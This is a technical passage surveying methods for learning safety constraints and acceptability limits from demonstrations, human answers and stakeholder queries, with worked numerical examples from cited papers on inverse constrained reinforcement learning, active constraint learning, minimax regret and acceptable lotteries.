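For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and a model misclassifies 14% of each group. It accepts 14 unsafe responses and rejects 126 safe ones. With a stricter threshold, it might accept 5 unsafe responses and reject 300 safe ones. Accuracy falls from 86% to about 70%, but if accepting an unsafe response counts as 50 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the weighted total of errors falls from 826 to 550.

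The rule depends on the estimates of p being accurate at the values that affect its decisions. For example, about 2% of the responses that the model gives a 2% probability of harm should turn out to be unsafe. The designer has to collect fresh labels to check this, and a sample of 100 such responses would contain only about two unsafe ones, too few to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 4%.

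### Inferring limits from forgone reward

A driver may keep a safe distance every day without being able to state it in metres. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning aims to recover such limits from demonstrations. The usual version assumes that the reward an expert is pursuing is known. When the expert passes up some of that reward, the learner attributes the loss to a constraint. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrates the procedure on a grid. The learner plans the shortest route to the goal and compares it with the expert's. If the routes differ, it marks part of its own as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until the two match.

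*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gave this idea a statistical form and tested it on simulated behaviour and recordings of people walking around an obstacle. In its model, the expert never takes a forbidden route and takes each permitted one with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. Suppose a motorway has a reward of 10, a ring road 9 and a farm track 5, and the expert takes the ring road on all ten trips.

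| Forbidden | Probability of the ring road on one trip | Probability on all ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | About 1 in 530,000 |
| Motorway | 98% | 83% |
| Motorway and farm track | 100% | 100% |

A single trip is weak evidence, since an unconstrained expert would take the ring road about a quarter of the time. Ten such trips make it very likely that something rules out the motorway. They provide almost no evidence about the farm track, which the expert had little reason to use anyway. The last two rows both fit the behaviour, and the one that forbids more fits slightly better. A learner that used only fit to choose constraints would therefore end up forbidding everything the expert did not do.

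Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that raises the probability of the demonstrations most. In a version the survey describes, each added constraint also carries a penalty. Here, forbidding the motorway raises the log probability of the demonstrations by 13.0 and forbidding the farm track raises it by a further 0.2, so with a penalty of 1 per route, the method would forbid only the motorway. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2020, extends the approach to continuous situations and actions, where a learner cannot list every forbidden item, so a neural network estimates the probability that each action is permitted.

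Choosing the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour leads to false acceptances. Suppose the farm track is flooded, but the expert would have avoided it even if it were dry. The learner then has no evidence that the track is unsafe. When the car has to make a delivery to the farm, the track becomes the best route and the learned constraint lets the car take it. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do leads to false rejections, and the car never reaches the farm even if the track is dry. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) look for a middle course by scoring each action on both its expected reward and its estimated safety.

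Demonstrations of other tasks can reduce the ambiguity, because each task gives the expert a reason to go somewhere new. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They show that demonstrations can determine a constraint uniquely, up to scale, but only if there are as many distinct experts as combinations of situation and action, and the constraint restricts what each expert does. A grid with 100 cells and four moves would require 400 experts. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, request demonstrations with informative start and goal positions. In their experiments, this produced more accurate constraints than requesting demonstrations at random.

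Kim and colleagues aim for a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe, because they consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. For a single task, their algorithm uses the expert's expected cost as the threshold. This avoids having to determine what people would tolerate, but if the expert drives far more cautiously than passengers require, the car will too.

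#### Unknown rewards and different brakes

The inference also depends on knowing the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, in which a constraint allows the second at most 75% of the time. An expert who chooses by the same exponential rule, with a reward of 0 for the first action and 2 for the second, would take the second 88% of the time without the constraint and 75% with it. An unconstrained expert with a reward of only 1.1 for the second action would also take it 75% of the time, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the expert is obeying a limit or has a weaker preference. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, for this reason, methods in this field generally assume observable rewards.

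A learned constraint may describe the expert's equipment as well as the danger. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who avoids trees in a forest. The driver avoids both crashes and every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. A constraint that forbids only crashes has the same best policies as one that also forbids those combinations, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 5 needs 40. A constraint learned from the first car would allow the second to travel at that speed 30 metres from a tree, which is too close for it to stop by braking.

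Many methods also need examples of unsafe behaviour, which may be dangerous to collect. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that generates these examples artificially. It uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves, then uses the model to find nearby behaviours with more reward. Since the expert did not choose these behaviours, the method treats them as evidence of where the constraint lies. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. It assumes that no small change would have improved the expert's demonstration, so if a driver overlooks a faster, acceptable line through a bend, the method may learn to forbid that line.

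### Treating mixtures of safe demonstrations as safe

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid the need to know what the expert wanted. They describe each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as close passes and minutes of speeding. If every constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of these totals, any mixture of safe policies is safe as well. For two demonstrations with totals f₁ and f₂, unknown weights φ, an unknown limit ξ and any mixing proportion q between 0 and 1,

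φ·(q f₁ + (1 − q) f₂) = q(φ·f₁) + (1 − q)(φ·f₂) ≤ ξ.

The learner accepts any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrations' totals, so it never has to find φ or ξ. It looks for the best of these policies for the new task.

Suppose that each hour one driver makes four close passes and never speeds, while another makes none but speeds for six minutes. A policy with two close passes and three minutes of speeding is then safe. A policy with one close pass and one minute of speeding looks milder but is outside the accepted set, because the method does not assume that fewer close passes are better. Adding a third demonstration, in which the car stays parked, would bring this policy into the set.

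The proof requires every demonstration to be safe and all demonstrators to have obeyed the same limits. It also requires the designer to have chosen the right features, and it covers only the averages of those features. Suppose a demonstrator passes cyclists closely at low speed on half of trips and leaves them more room at high speed on the other half. A second policy passes closely at high speed on half of its trips and leaves more room at low speed on the rest. Both have the same average closeness and speed, so the method accepts the second policy even though cyclists may find its close, fast passes terrifying. To prevent this, the designer has to add a feature that counts passes that are both close and fast.

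In a simulated four-way junction, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from demonstrations of left and right turns, then had the car drive straight on. Every policy that the optimiser found within the learned constraints was safe. When the constraints were too tight for it to find one, the car stopped before the junction and received no reward. High rewards required about 200 demonstrations. With methods that instead inferred a reward from the same demonstrations, the car usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles. An algorithm generated the demonstrations under limits that the researchers had set, so the experiment does not test whether human drivers share one set of limits.

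Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the mixtures, some constraints fit all the demonstrations and forbid that policy. Kim and colleagues make two such assumptions, that the rewards are known and that their class of candidate constraints contains the true one. If the true constraint is missing, some of the additional behaviours their method permits may be false acceptances.

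## Choosing questions by what the decision needs

A designer who queries people can choose the questions, which isn't possible when learning from existing demonstrations. Few decisions require knowing the whole boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour accurately. In the example with options A, B and C, only A was still worth asking about once B was known to be acceptable. Even for A, the designer only needs to know whether its harm exceeds 4, because a harm of 5 and a harm of 9 lead to the same choice.

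### How many answers a decision takes

Lindner and colleagues call their car-controller problem constrained linear best-arm identification, where an "arm" is an option. An option with a list x of d features has a known benefit θᵀx and a harm φᵀx, which is learned from noisy answers and must not exceed the limit τ. If τ is also unknown, the designer can add a feature that has the same value for every option and learn its weight along with the others. The threshold then becomes zero, and φᵀx is the amount by which an option exceeds the limit.

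Any method needs a certain number of answers. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the method may return the wrong option with probability at most δ. Let λ(x) be the share of queries that go to option x. The expected number of answers N then satisfies

E[N] ≥ 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) · max ‖x‖² / (φᵀx)²,

where the maximum runs over the options with at least as much benefit as the best acceptable one.

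The numerator, ‖x‖², is the uncertainty about an option's harm under the chosen split of queries. It equals xᵀA⁻¹x, where A is the sum of λ(x)·xxᵀ over all options. If the options have no features in common, this is 1/λ(x), so an option that receives a tenth of the queries has an uncertainty of 10. If they share features, a query about one option also helps with others. For example, suppose the designer collects 100 answers about a controller that only drives close to other cars and 100 about one that only drives fast. If harm is a weighted sum of features, the designer then knows the harm of a controller halfway between them as precisely as if all 200 answers had been about that controller.

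The denominator is the squared distance from the limit, so an option half as far from it needs four times as many answers. In the original table, B's harm is exactly at the limit, so its distance is zero, the bound is infinite, and no number of noisy answers can establish that B is acceptable. This is a problem because the best option is often close to the limit. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a margin and treating an option as acceptable only if it is at least that far inside the limit.

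The restriction to beneficial options comes from the proof, which uses the smallest change in φ that would change the right choice. That choice changes only if the best acceptable option becomes unacceptable or an option with more benefit becomes acceptable, so the harm of an option with less benefit is irrelevant.

### Adaptive Constraint Learning

A designer cannot plan queries directly from the bound, because the bound depends on the unknown harms. Lindner and colleagues propose an algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), that instead works in rounds and keeps a list of options that could still change the choice.

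1. At the start, every option is undecided.
2. ACOL picks the split of queries that makes the largest uncertainty among the undecided options as small as possible. The queries may concern other options if those are more informative.
3. It collects a fixed number of answers in that split and estimates φ by least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to noisy data.
4. It puts an interval around each option's estimated harm. The half-width is √(2 log(|X|/δ_t)) · ‖x‖, where |X| is the number of options, δ_t is the error probability allowed in round t, and ‖x‖ now comes from the queries asked in that round.
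5. If the whole interval is above zero, the option is unacceptable. If no part of it is above zero, the option is acceptable. ACOL removes both kinds from the undecided list, along with every option that has less benefit than the best one known to be acceptable.
6. If any options are still undecided, a new round begins with intervals half as wide. Otherwise ACOL recommends the acceptable option with the most benefit.

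Suppose passengers in a simulator say whether each ride was acceptable, and the manufacturer wants the fastest controller that at most half of them reject. If a rejection counts as +1 and an acceptance as −1, the average answer is above zero exactly when more than half reject the ride. With four controllers that have no features in common and a δ of 0.05, ACOL's formula sets the first round at 945 answers, or about 236 per controller. This gives an interval of 12.5 percentage points either side of each controller's observed share of rejections.

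| Controller | Benefit | True share rejecting | Observed share | Interval | After round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 80% | 78% | 65.5–90.5% | Unacceptable |
| Brisk | 8 | 60% | 57% | 44.5–69.5% | Undecided |
| Steady | 6 | 30% | 32% | 19.5–44.5% | Acceptable |
| Hesitant | 3 | 40% | 42% | 29.5–54.5% | Dropped, less benefit than Steady |

Only Brisk is left, so all 1,122 answers in the second round concern it, and the interval shrinks to 6.25 points on either side. If 61% now reject Brisk, the interval runs from about 55% to 67%. Brisk is then unacceptable, so ACOL stops and recommends Steady after 2,067 answers in total. The manufacturer doesn't learn whether Hesitant is acceptable, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it. Measuring all four controllers this precisely would have taken almost 4,500 answers in the second round alone.

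The lower bound for this example is only about 144 answers, nearly three-quarters of them about Brisk. Part of the difference comes from ACOL's cautious guarantee. ACOL also discards all earlier answers when a new round begins, because its intervals are valid only for queries planned before their answers arrive. A greedy version, G-ACOL, keeps every answer and always asks next about the undecided option with the greatest uncertainty. Its guaranteed intervals must allow for queries that depend on earlier answers, which makes them wider by a factor of about √d.

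### From 100,000 answers to 1,000

Lindner and colleagues first tested ACOL on artificial problems, comparing it with a method that queried every option equally often and one that reduced uncertainty evenly across all options. Every method found the right option, so they differed only in how many answers they needed. In one problem, only two options mattered: the best acceptable one, just inside the limit, and a more beneficial one just outside it. All the other options were acceptable but less beneficial. As the researchers added irrelevant options, the other two methods needed more answers but ACOL did not. It needed nearly as few answers as an oracle, which uses the true harms to plan its queries and so cannot exist in practice. ACOL also needed fewer answers than the other two methods when the researchers generated the options at random.

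The researchers then replaced the interval widths from the theory with a much smaller fixed value, chosen after a little tuning on one artificial problem. With this change, the methods needed orders of magnitude fewer answers and still found the right option every time. G-ACOL usually needed the fewest answers among the tuned methods. But when the options were randomly generated, the simpler rule of asking about the undecided option with the most benefit did better.

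In the driving simulator, each answer was a yes or a no, and the probability of a rejection rose linearly with a controller's harm. ACOL needed the fewest answers of the methods with a guarantee, but still about 100,000. Tuned intervals reduced the number to about 1,000 but gave up the guarantee. The tuned methods returned the right controller in every run as long as the intervals were wider than a certain value. The researchers could find that value because they had set the limit themselves and knew which controller was right, but a manufacturer with real passengers doesn't know this. The manufacturer could first tune the widths on simulated passengers, but this helps only if real passengers are no more erratic than the simulated ones.

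Both numbers of answers are too large to collect from one person. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* that surveys in which people choose between alternatives usually ask each person about ten questions, to avoid tiring them. At that rate, 100,000 answers require 10,000 people and 1,000 answers require 100. A large manufacturer could recruit 100 passengers easily and perhaps 10,000, but an owner who wants her car to respect her own limit would have to supply all the answers herself. Asking her repeatedly about the same ride wouldn't help much, because the intervals assume that the errors in different answers are independent, and she is likely to remember what she said last time.

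Pooling many people's answers also averages out their disagreements. The resulting limit applies to the share of people who object, so it does not protect a rider among the 30% who reject Steady.

Many of the questions go toward settling distinctions that may not matter to anybody. If 52% of passengers rejected Brisk instead of 60%, the lower bound on the number of answers needed about Brisk alone would rise from about 106 to about 2,650. Few manufacturers would pay for that many answers to tell 52% from 50%. Lindner and colleagues suggest a variant that can stop at any time and recommend the best option known to be acceptable so far. In the example, that option is already Steady after the first round, so the second round would not have changed the recommendation.

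### Minimax regret

The manufacturer can't know this after the first round, but it can work out how much benefit it could lose by stopping there. The regret of a choice is the benefit it gives up compared with the best choice the manufacturer could have made with full knowledge. Stopping after the first round and picking Steady has a regret of 2 if Brisk is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The manufacturer can weigh that loss of at most 2 units of benefit against collecting 1,122 more answers. ACOL doesn't make this comparison, and would ask the same questions if Brisk were better by only 0.01.

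Minimax-regret elicitation also uses the worst case to choose the questions. Vayanos and colleagues developed their version for agencies choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. An official may struggle to say how much fairness is worth relative to effectiveness, but can say which of two policies is better. The method uses these comparisons to learn the weights in the official's utility function, which measures how good each policy is overall. It does not learn an acceptability limit, and comparisons alone could not locate one. However, its rule for choosing questions does not depend on whether it is learning weights or a limit.

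Suppose an effective policy scores 10 for effectiveness and 0 for fairness, a balanced policy scores 6 for both, and a fair policy scores 0 for effectiveness and 10 for fairness. If the official's weight on effectiveness is w and the weight on fairness is 1 − w, the policies' utilities are 10w, 6 and 10(1 − w). When w is unknown, the balanced policy is the safest recommendation because its regret is at most 4, while either of the others could have a regret of 10. For each possible question, the method works out the best recommendation after each answer and assumes it will get the less helpful answer.

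| Question | Regret if the official prefers the first | Regret if the official prefers the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 |
| Effective or balanced? | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective or fair? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking an official to compare the effective and balanced policies might identify the best policy with certainty, because an official who prefers the effective one must have a w above 0.6, which makes that policy the best of the three. The method still asks for a comparison of the effective and fair policies, because that comparison leaves a regret of at most 1 whichever policy the official prefers.

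A designer could maximise the utility that a recommendation is guaranteed to deliver instead of minimising worst-case regret. The balanced policy always delivers 6, and if w is 0.5 no policy delivers more, so by that standard neither question is worth asking. Vayanos and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the available recommendations form a convex set, so that a blend of any two is also available, no question can raise the guaranteed utility. This is a good reason to use regret when choosing questions, since an official who is unsure of the weights gets little help from a standard by which no question is worth asking.

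Officials can also make mistakes. ACOL averages errors out, while Vayanos and colleagues assume that the amounts by which answers contradict the official's true utilities add up to at most Γ. Their method excludes only weights that would require a larger total. If people err more than Γ allows, it may exclude the true weights, and later answers can't restore them. In tests where the real errors were larger or smaller than the method assumed, its recommendations became only slightly worse.

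On artificial problems where each question could depend on the previous answers, the method's worst regret on a normalised scale was 0.38. The best of five alternatives scored 0.58 and random questions 0.77. For the housing case, Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 homeless adults to estimate how 25 candidate policies would perform on 17 attributes, such as the share of people of each race who would still be housed after a year. They then simulated 50 decision-makers who weighted these attributes differently, instead of putting the questions to housing officials. After seven comparisons, the method recommended the best policy to all of them if their answers were consistent, and a policy ranked sixth or higher if they were not.

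People will tolerate seven questions, but that number can't be compared directly with ACOL's 1,000, because ACOL needs most of its questions to deal with noise. If every passenger shared one limit and never erred, the manufacturer in the example could start with the most beneficial controller and work downwards. Three questions would be enough, because passengers would reject Fast, reject Brisk and accept Steady.

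Minimax regret compares options on a single scale, so using it with acceptability limits would require the designer to state how much benefit would make up for an unacceptable choice. Constraints are meant to make that trade-off unnecessary. The designer can avoid it by applying regret only to options already known to be acceptable, as with Steady above. The regret is then the benefit lost through caution.

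### Learning hidden requirements from remarks

Getting more information from each answer also reduces the number of answers needed. A passenger who says the car passed too close to a cyclist reveals more than one who only says no, because the complaint applies to every controller that passes as closely. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* uses this idea in TRACE, an algorithm that searches for a user's hidden requirements. TRACE assumes that the user has K fixed requirements, all of them on a list of H candidates.

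Suppose the user wants a comedy from the 1990s. TRACE starts with no requirements and tests one candidate, such as "from the 1980s", by showing the user films from that decade. If the user replies that they wanted a film from the 1990s, a detector registers a contradiction and TRACE rejects the candidate. A second component, the extractor, tries to identify the violated requirement and adds "from the 1990s" to the list of suggestions to test next. If the user instead replies that they wanted a comedy, the extractor records that suggestion, but the test continues because the reply doesn't contradict "from the 1980s". When a candidate passes a fixed number of tests, TRACE commits to it and tests further candidates together with it. Each set of accumulated requirements is a node in a tree, and each branch adds one requirement.

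TRACE never withdraws a requirement it has committed to, so one wrong commitment could exclude every film the user would like. The tests exist to prevent this. If each test has a 30% chance of contradicting a wrong candidate, that candidate has a 17% chance of surviving five tests and a 0.5% chance of surviving fifteen.

The paper proves a guarantee for each of two versions of TRACE. The blind version ignores the extractor and picks candidates at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a region in which every option meets all the requirements after testing at most H·log(2K/δ) candidates, where H is the number of candidates in the list and K is the number of true requirements. For 60 candidates, three true requirements and δ = 0.05, the limit is 288 candidates. If remarks contradict wrong candidates at least 30% of the time, testing each candidate takes 32 remarks, for a total of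 about 9,200. The guided version tests the extractor's suggestions first, and its limit is (64/p)·(K + log(4/δ)) candidates, where p is the probability that the extractor names a missing requirement when a remark contradicts the candidate under test. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the list, but its constant is large. With p = 0.8 and the same K and δ, it is 591 candidates, so the guided version has the better guarantee only for lists of more than about 120.

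In practice, guidance helped much sooner. The researchers used a variant of Mastermind, a game in which the player has to find a hidden sequence of colours. Their variant had three hidden requirements. As the list grew from 9 candidates to 60, the blind version's success rate fell from 100% to 74%, and the average number of candidates it tested rose from 9 to 51. With 60 candidates, the guided version succeeded 99% of the time and tested 18 on average.

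Both guarantees assume that the detector never registers a contradiction when there is none, and that wrong candidates produce contradictions often enough for the tests to catch them. The guarantee for the guided version also assumes that the extractor never names a false requirement, and that every wrong candidate is incompatible with the true requirements. The incompatibility assumption is plausible for a film's decade, since a film from the 1980s can't be from the 1990s, but it fails for many driving rules. If the only true requirement is to leave cyclists enough room, a false candidate that forbids speeds above 40 kilometres per hour is compatible with it, and the guarantee does not apply. A requirement missing from the list is worse for either version, because TRACE can never commit to it and may recommend options that violate it.

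On a film-recommendation benchmark, the guided version succeeded in 73% of cases with a limit of 20 lists of films and in 86% with a limit of 60. Methods that put the same feedback into a language model's prompt reached at most 42% and 48%, respectively. They used a small, four-billion-parameter model, so a stronger one might narrow the gap. A comparison in which both sides used the same decoded remarks shows the value of testing more clearly. With its default settings, the guided version succeeded in 90% of cases, while the best method that committed to every extracted requirement immediately succeeded in 23%. When the researchers replaced half of the extracted requirements with false ones, the success rates fell to 60% and 8%.

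With one test per candidate, the guided version still succeeded 65% of the time and needed only 4.4 rounds of feedback on average, which one person could easily provide. But the remarks came from benchmark programs, and a rule-based detector could interpret them reliably. When the blind version used a language model as its detector instead, the share of runs in which it ever found a successful list fell from 57% to 21%. Real users don't speak in templates, so a deployed system would probably need a language model to interpret their remarks, and this result suggests that the detector would be its weak point.

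Without a known objective, TRACE also can't skip requirements that wouldn't affect the choice, so it has to look for every listed requirement the traveller has. A designer who wants the cheapest trip that meets a traveller's other requirements would only need to ask whether that trip is within budget, not how much the traveller is willing to spend.

Even when a system finds all the requirements, it still has to produce an option that meets them. In a test on 50 travel-planning requests, with two language models writing the plans, TRACE committed to every requirement in 84% of cases with one model and 86% with the other. But only 16% of the first model's final plans passed all the checks, compared with 90% of the second's.

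## Finding a decision that every stakeholder accepts

A limit learned from pooled answers can still leave three in ten passengers objecting to the ride. That isn't good enough when each party can block the decision, as when a hospital, a safety team and a regulator must all approve the same system. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) looks for a decision that all the stakeholders accept, using only their yes-or-no answers to proposals.

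In their model, n stakeholders judge a menu of m options. Stakeholder i has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option, written u_i1 to u_im, and a threshold τ_i. The developer proposes a lottery that picks option 1 with probability x₁, option 2 with probability x₂, and so on. Stakeholder i accepts it if the expected utility reaches the threshold:

x₁u_i1 + x₂u_i2 + … + x_m u_im ≥ τ_i.

A higher utility is better, so the threshold is a minimum instead of a ceiling on harm. The developer sees neither the utilities nor the thresholds. In each query, the developer shows one lottery to one stakeholder. The search must end with either a lottery that every stakeholder accepts or a proof that none exists. In one of the paper's examples, the lottery is a service that routes 90% of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a more robust one.

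### An acceptable mixture of three rejected options

Choo and colleagues illustrate the model with three stakeholders and three options.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders. Stakeholders 2 and 3 reject option 1, stakeholder 3 rejects option 2, and stakeholders 1 and 2 reject option 3. But all three accept the lottery in the last column. Stakeholder 3, for example, gets 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3.

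The lottery works only because each limit applies to an average. Stakeholder 3 would reject options 1 and 2 outright, and 85% of draws produce one of them. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) recommends that safety requirements that allow no exceptions be imposed directly on the candidate lotteries. The developer could do this by removing any option that breaks such a requirement from the menu before the search begins.

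### Recovering one stakeholder's boundary

With three options, we can draw the lotteries as points in a triangle whose corners are the options. Since expected utility is a weighted sum of the probabilities, a straight line separates the lotteries a stakeholder accepts from those they reject. Two points on the line are enough to draw it. With m options, the boundary is a hyperplane, and m − 1 affinely independent points on it determine it.

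The procedure first asks the stakeholder about each option on its own. A stakeholder who gives the same answer for every option must give that answer for every lottery. Stakeholder 2 accepts option 2 and rejects options 1 and 3. The answer therefore changes from no to yes exactly once along the edge of the triangle from option 3 to option 2, and a binary search can locate the change. Stakeholder 2 accepts an even mixture, so the change must occur at a share of option 2 below 50%. Stakeholder 2 then rejects shares of 25% and 37.5% and accepts 43.75%. Each answer halves the interval, and after eight answers the change is known to lie between 39.8% and 40.2%.

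A binary search normally narrows an interval without ever reaching an exact value. Choo and colleagues get an exact value by assuming that all utilities and thresholds are multiples of a known step ε, here 0.1. The turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε, or 10. Two different fractions of this kind are at least ε² = 0.01 apart, so the last interval can contain only one of them, 2/5. A second search, between options 1 and 2, gives 5/8. The line through these two points is the boundary of

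1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1,

which accepts exactly the same lotteries as stakeholder 2's utilities and threshold. The developer still doesn't know those utilities, because many other sets of numbers would produce the same line.

This took 19 queries, three about single options and eight for each edge. In general, the number of queries grows in proportion to m log(1/ε). With three options, reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the total only from 19 to 33.

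### Proposals that decide whose boundary to learn

A developer could learn all three boundaries with 57 queries, then use a linear programme (a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear limits) to find a lottery inside them. The paper's main algorithm instead learns a stakeholder's boundary only after that stakeholder has rejected a proposal.

1. Among the lotteries that satisfy every boundary learned so far, propose the one with the largest share of option 1, settling ties by the share of option 2, and so on.
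2. Show the proposal, one by one, to the stakeholders whose boundaries are still unknown.
3. If they all accept, return the proposal.
4. Otherwise, learn the boundary of the first one who rejects it and go back to step 1.

If no lottery satisfies the learned boundaries, then no lottery can satisfy everybody, and the algorithm stops there.

In the example, the first proposal is to pick option 1 with certainty. Stakeholder 1 accepts it and stakeholder 2 rejects it. After stakeholder 2's boundary is learned, the next proposal is the lottery (0.375, 0.625, 0). Stakeholder 1 accepts it, but stakeholder 3 rejects this lottery, which never picks option 3. The third proposal, about (0.297, 0.578, 0.125), satisfies both learned boundaries, and stakeholder 1 accepts it too. The search has taken 43 queries, without learning stakeholder 1's boundary.

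Favouring option 1 is arbitrary. Running the loop with any other option favoured leads to different questions and answers.

| Option favoured | Boundaries learned, in order | Final lottery | Utilities of stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, then 3 | (0.297, 0.578, 0.125) | 0.669, 0.700, 0.300 |
| 2 | 3, then 1 | (0.125, 0.750, 0.125) | 0.600, 0.838, 0.300 |
| 3 | 1, then 2 | (0.231, 0.538, 0.231) | 0.600, 0.700, 0.385 |

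In each run, the two stakeholders whose boundaries the developer learns get exactly their minimum, and the third gets more. An apparently technical tie-breaking rule therefore decides who gets only the minimum. Each of the three final lotteries also lies on two people's boundaries, so a small error in either boundary would make the result unacceptable.

#### Asking the likely objectors first

The number of queries also depends on the order in which the developer approaches stakeholders. Suppose the options are a fast system and a safe one, the loop favours the fast one, and nine stakeholders require the safe system's share to be at least 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If the developer starts with the most lenient stakeholder and works up to the strictest, each new proposal satisfies one person but the next rejects it, so the developer learns all nine boundaries, which takes 99 queries. If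 the developer starts with the strictest, the next proposal gives the safe system a 90% share and the other eight accept it, so the developer learns only one boundary and needs 19 queries.

Choo and colleagues suggest ranking stakeholders by how likely they are to object, using past reviews, for instance. If the search learns R boundaries, the number of queries is at most proportional to (n + m log(1/ε))·R. A bad ranking increases the number of queries but can't produce a wrong result, because the loop still obtains an acceptance or learns a boundary from every stakeholder before it returns a lottery. A developer can also start with a promising lottery, such as the mixture from the previous release. The search ends after n queries if everyone accepts that lottery. Otherwise, the lottery can still shorten the binary searches by giving them a starting point near the boundary.

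### Adding an objective

The algorithm finds an acceptable lottery, not the best one. Nothing in its aim prevents it from returning a mixture that barely improves on the current system when a much better one would also be acceptable. The paper doesn't pursue a separate objective, but its method suggests how to include one. In step 1, the developer can maximise a known expected benefit,

f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + … + f_m x_m,

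within the learned boundaries, and leave the other steps unchanged.

This inference holds because each proposal is the best lottery under some of the stakeholders' limits, and adding the remaining limits cannot raise the best achievable benefit. So if everyone accepts a proposal, no other lottery that everyone accepts can be better.

With benefits of 10, 6 and 3 for the three options, the loop makes the same proposals as when it favoured option 1. Their benefits are 10, 7.5 and 6.81, and the last is the highest possible if every stakeholder must accept. The paper's own lottery, which gives each stakeholder a little more than the minimum, has a benefit of 6.55. The developer can also see from the falling values how much each refusal reduces the benefit. Satisfying stakeholder 3, after stakeholder 2, reduces it by 0.69.

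The argument holds only if the developer knows the benefit and it averages over the lottery in the same way as the utilities. If people also have to judge the benefit, the developer must learn it separately, and an error in the learned benefit can move the proposals towards the wrong part of the triangle.

### The price of consulting thousands of people

The loop may learn many boundaries that don't affect the final answer, as it did when it approached the lenient stakeholders first. If an acceptable lottery exists, at most m − 1 stakeholders determine which one the tie-breaking rule selects. With three options, at most two people determine it, even among 10,000 stakeholders. Choo and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that finds this small group without knowing in advance who belongs to it.

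Every stakeholder starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm draws a sample of 16(m − 1)² entries, in which stakeholders with higher weights are more likely to appear. It learns any boundaries in the sample that it doesn't already know and computes a lottery that satisfies the whole sample. It then shows this lottery to all n stakeholders. If anyone rejects it, the algorithm doubles the weight of everyone who did and draws a new sample.

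The weights work because any proposal that someone refuses is also refused by at least one member of the small group. Suppose the whole group accepts a proposal. It can't rank above the final answer, because under the tie-breaking rule the final answer is the highest-ranking lottery that the group accepts. It can't rank below it either, because the sample also accepts the final answer, which would have been proposed instead. The proposal must therefore be the final answer, which everybody accepts. So each failed round doubles the weight of at least one group member. The total weight grows slowly, because the people who reject a proposal hold on average at most 1/(8(m − 1)) of it, or a sixteenth for three options. Before long, the group's members have enough weight to appear in the sample together.

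The table gives the query bounds up to a constant factor, and then as numbers for 10,000 stakeholders, three options and a step of 0.01. The numbers use the constants in the paper's proofs and assume that an acceptable lottery exists.

| Method | Growth in queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn every boundary | nm log(1/ε) | 330,000 |
| Adaptive loop, worst case | n² + nm log(1/ε) | At most 50.3 million |
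| Randomised algorithm, on average | nm log n + min(n, m³ log n)·m log(1/ε) | At most 516,000 |
| Any method that is always correct, worst case | (n − k) + (k − 1) log(1/ε), where k is the smaller of n and m | At least 10,010 |

The n² in the second row comes from showing each new proposal to everyone whose boundary is still unknown, and it is pessimistic. The loop needs at most 30,066 queries if it learns only two boundaries, and it is certain to need fewer queries than learning every boundary as long as it learns no more than 31.

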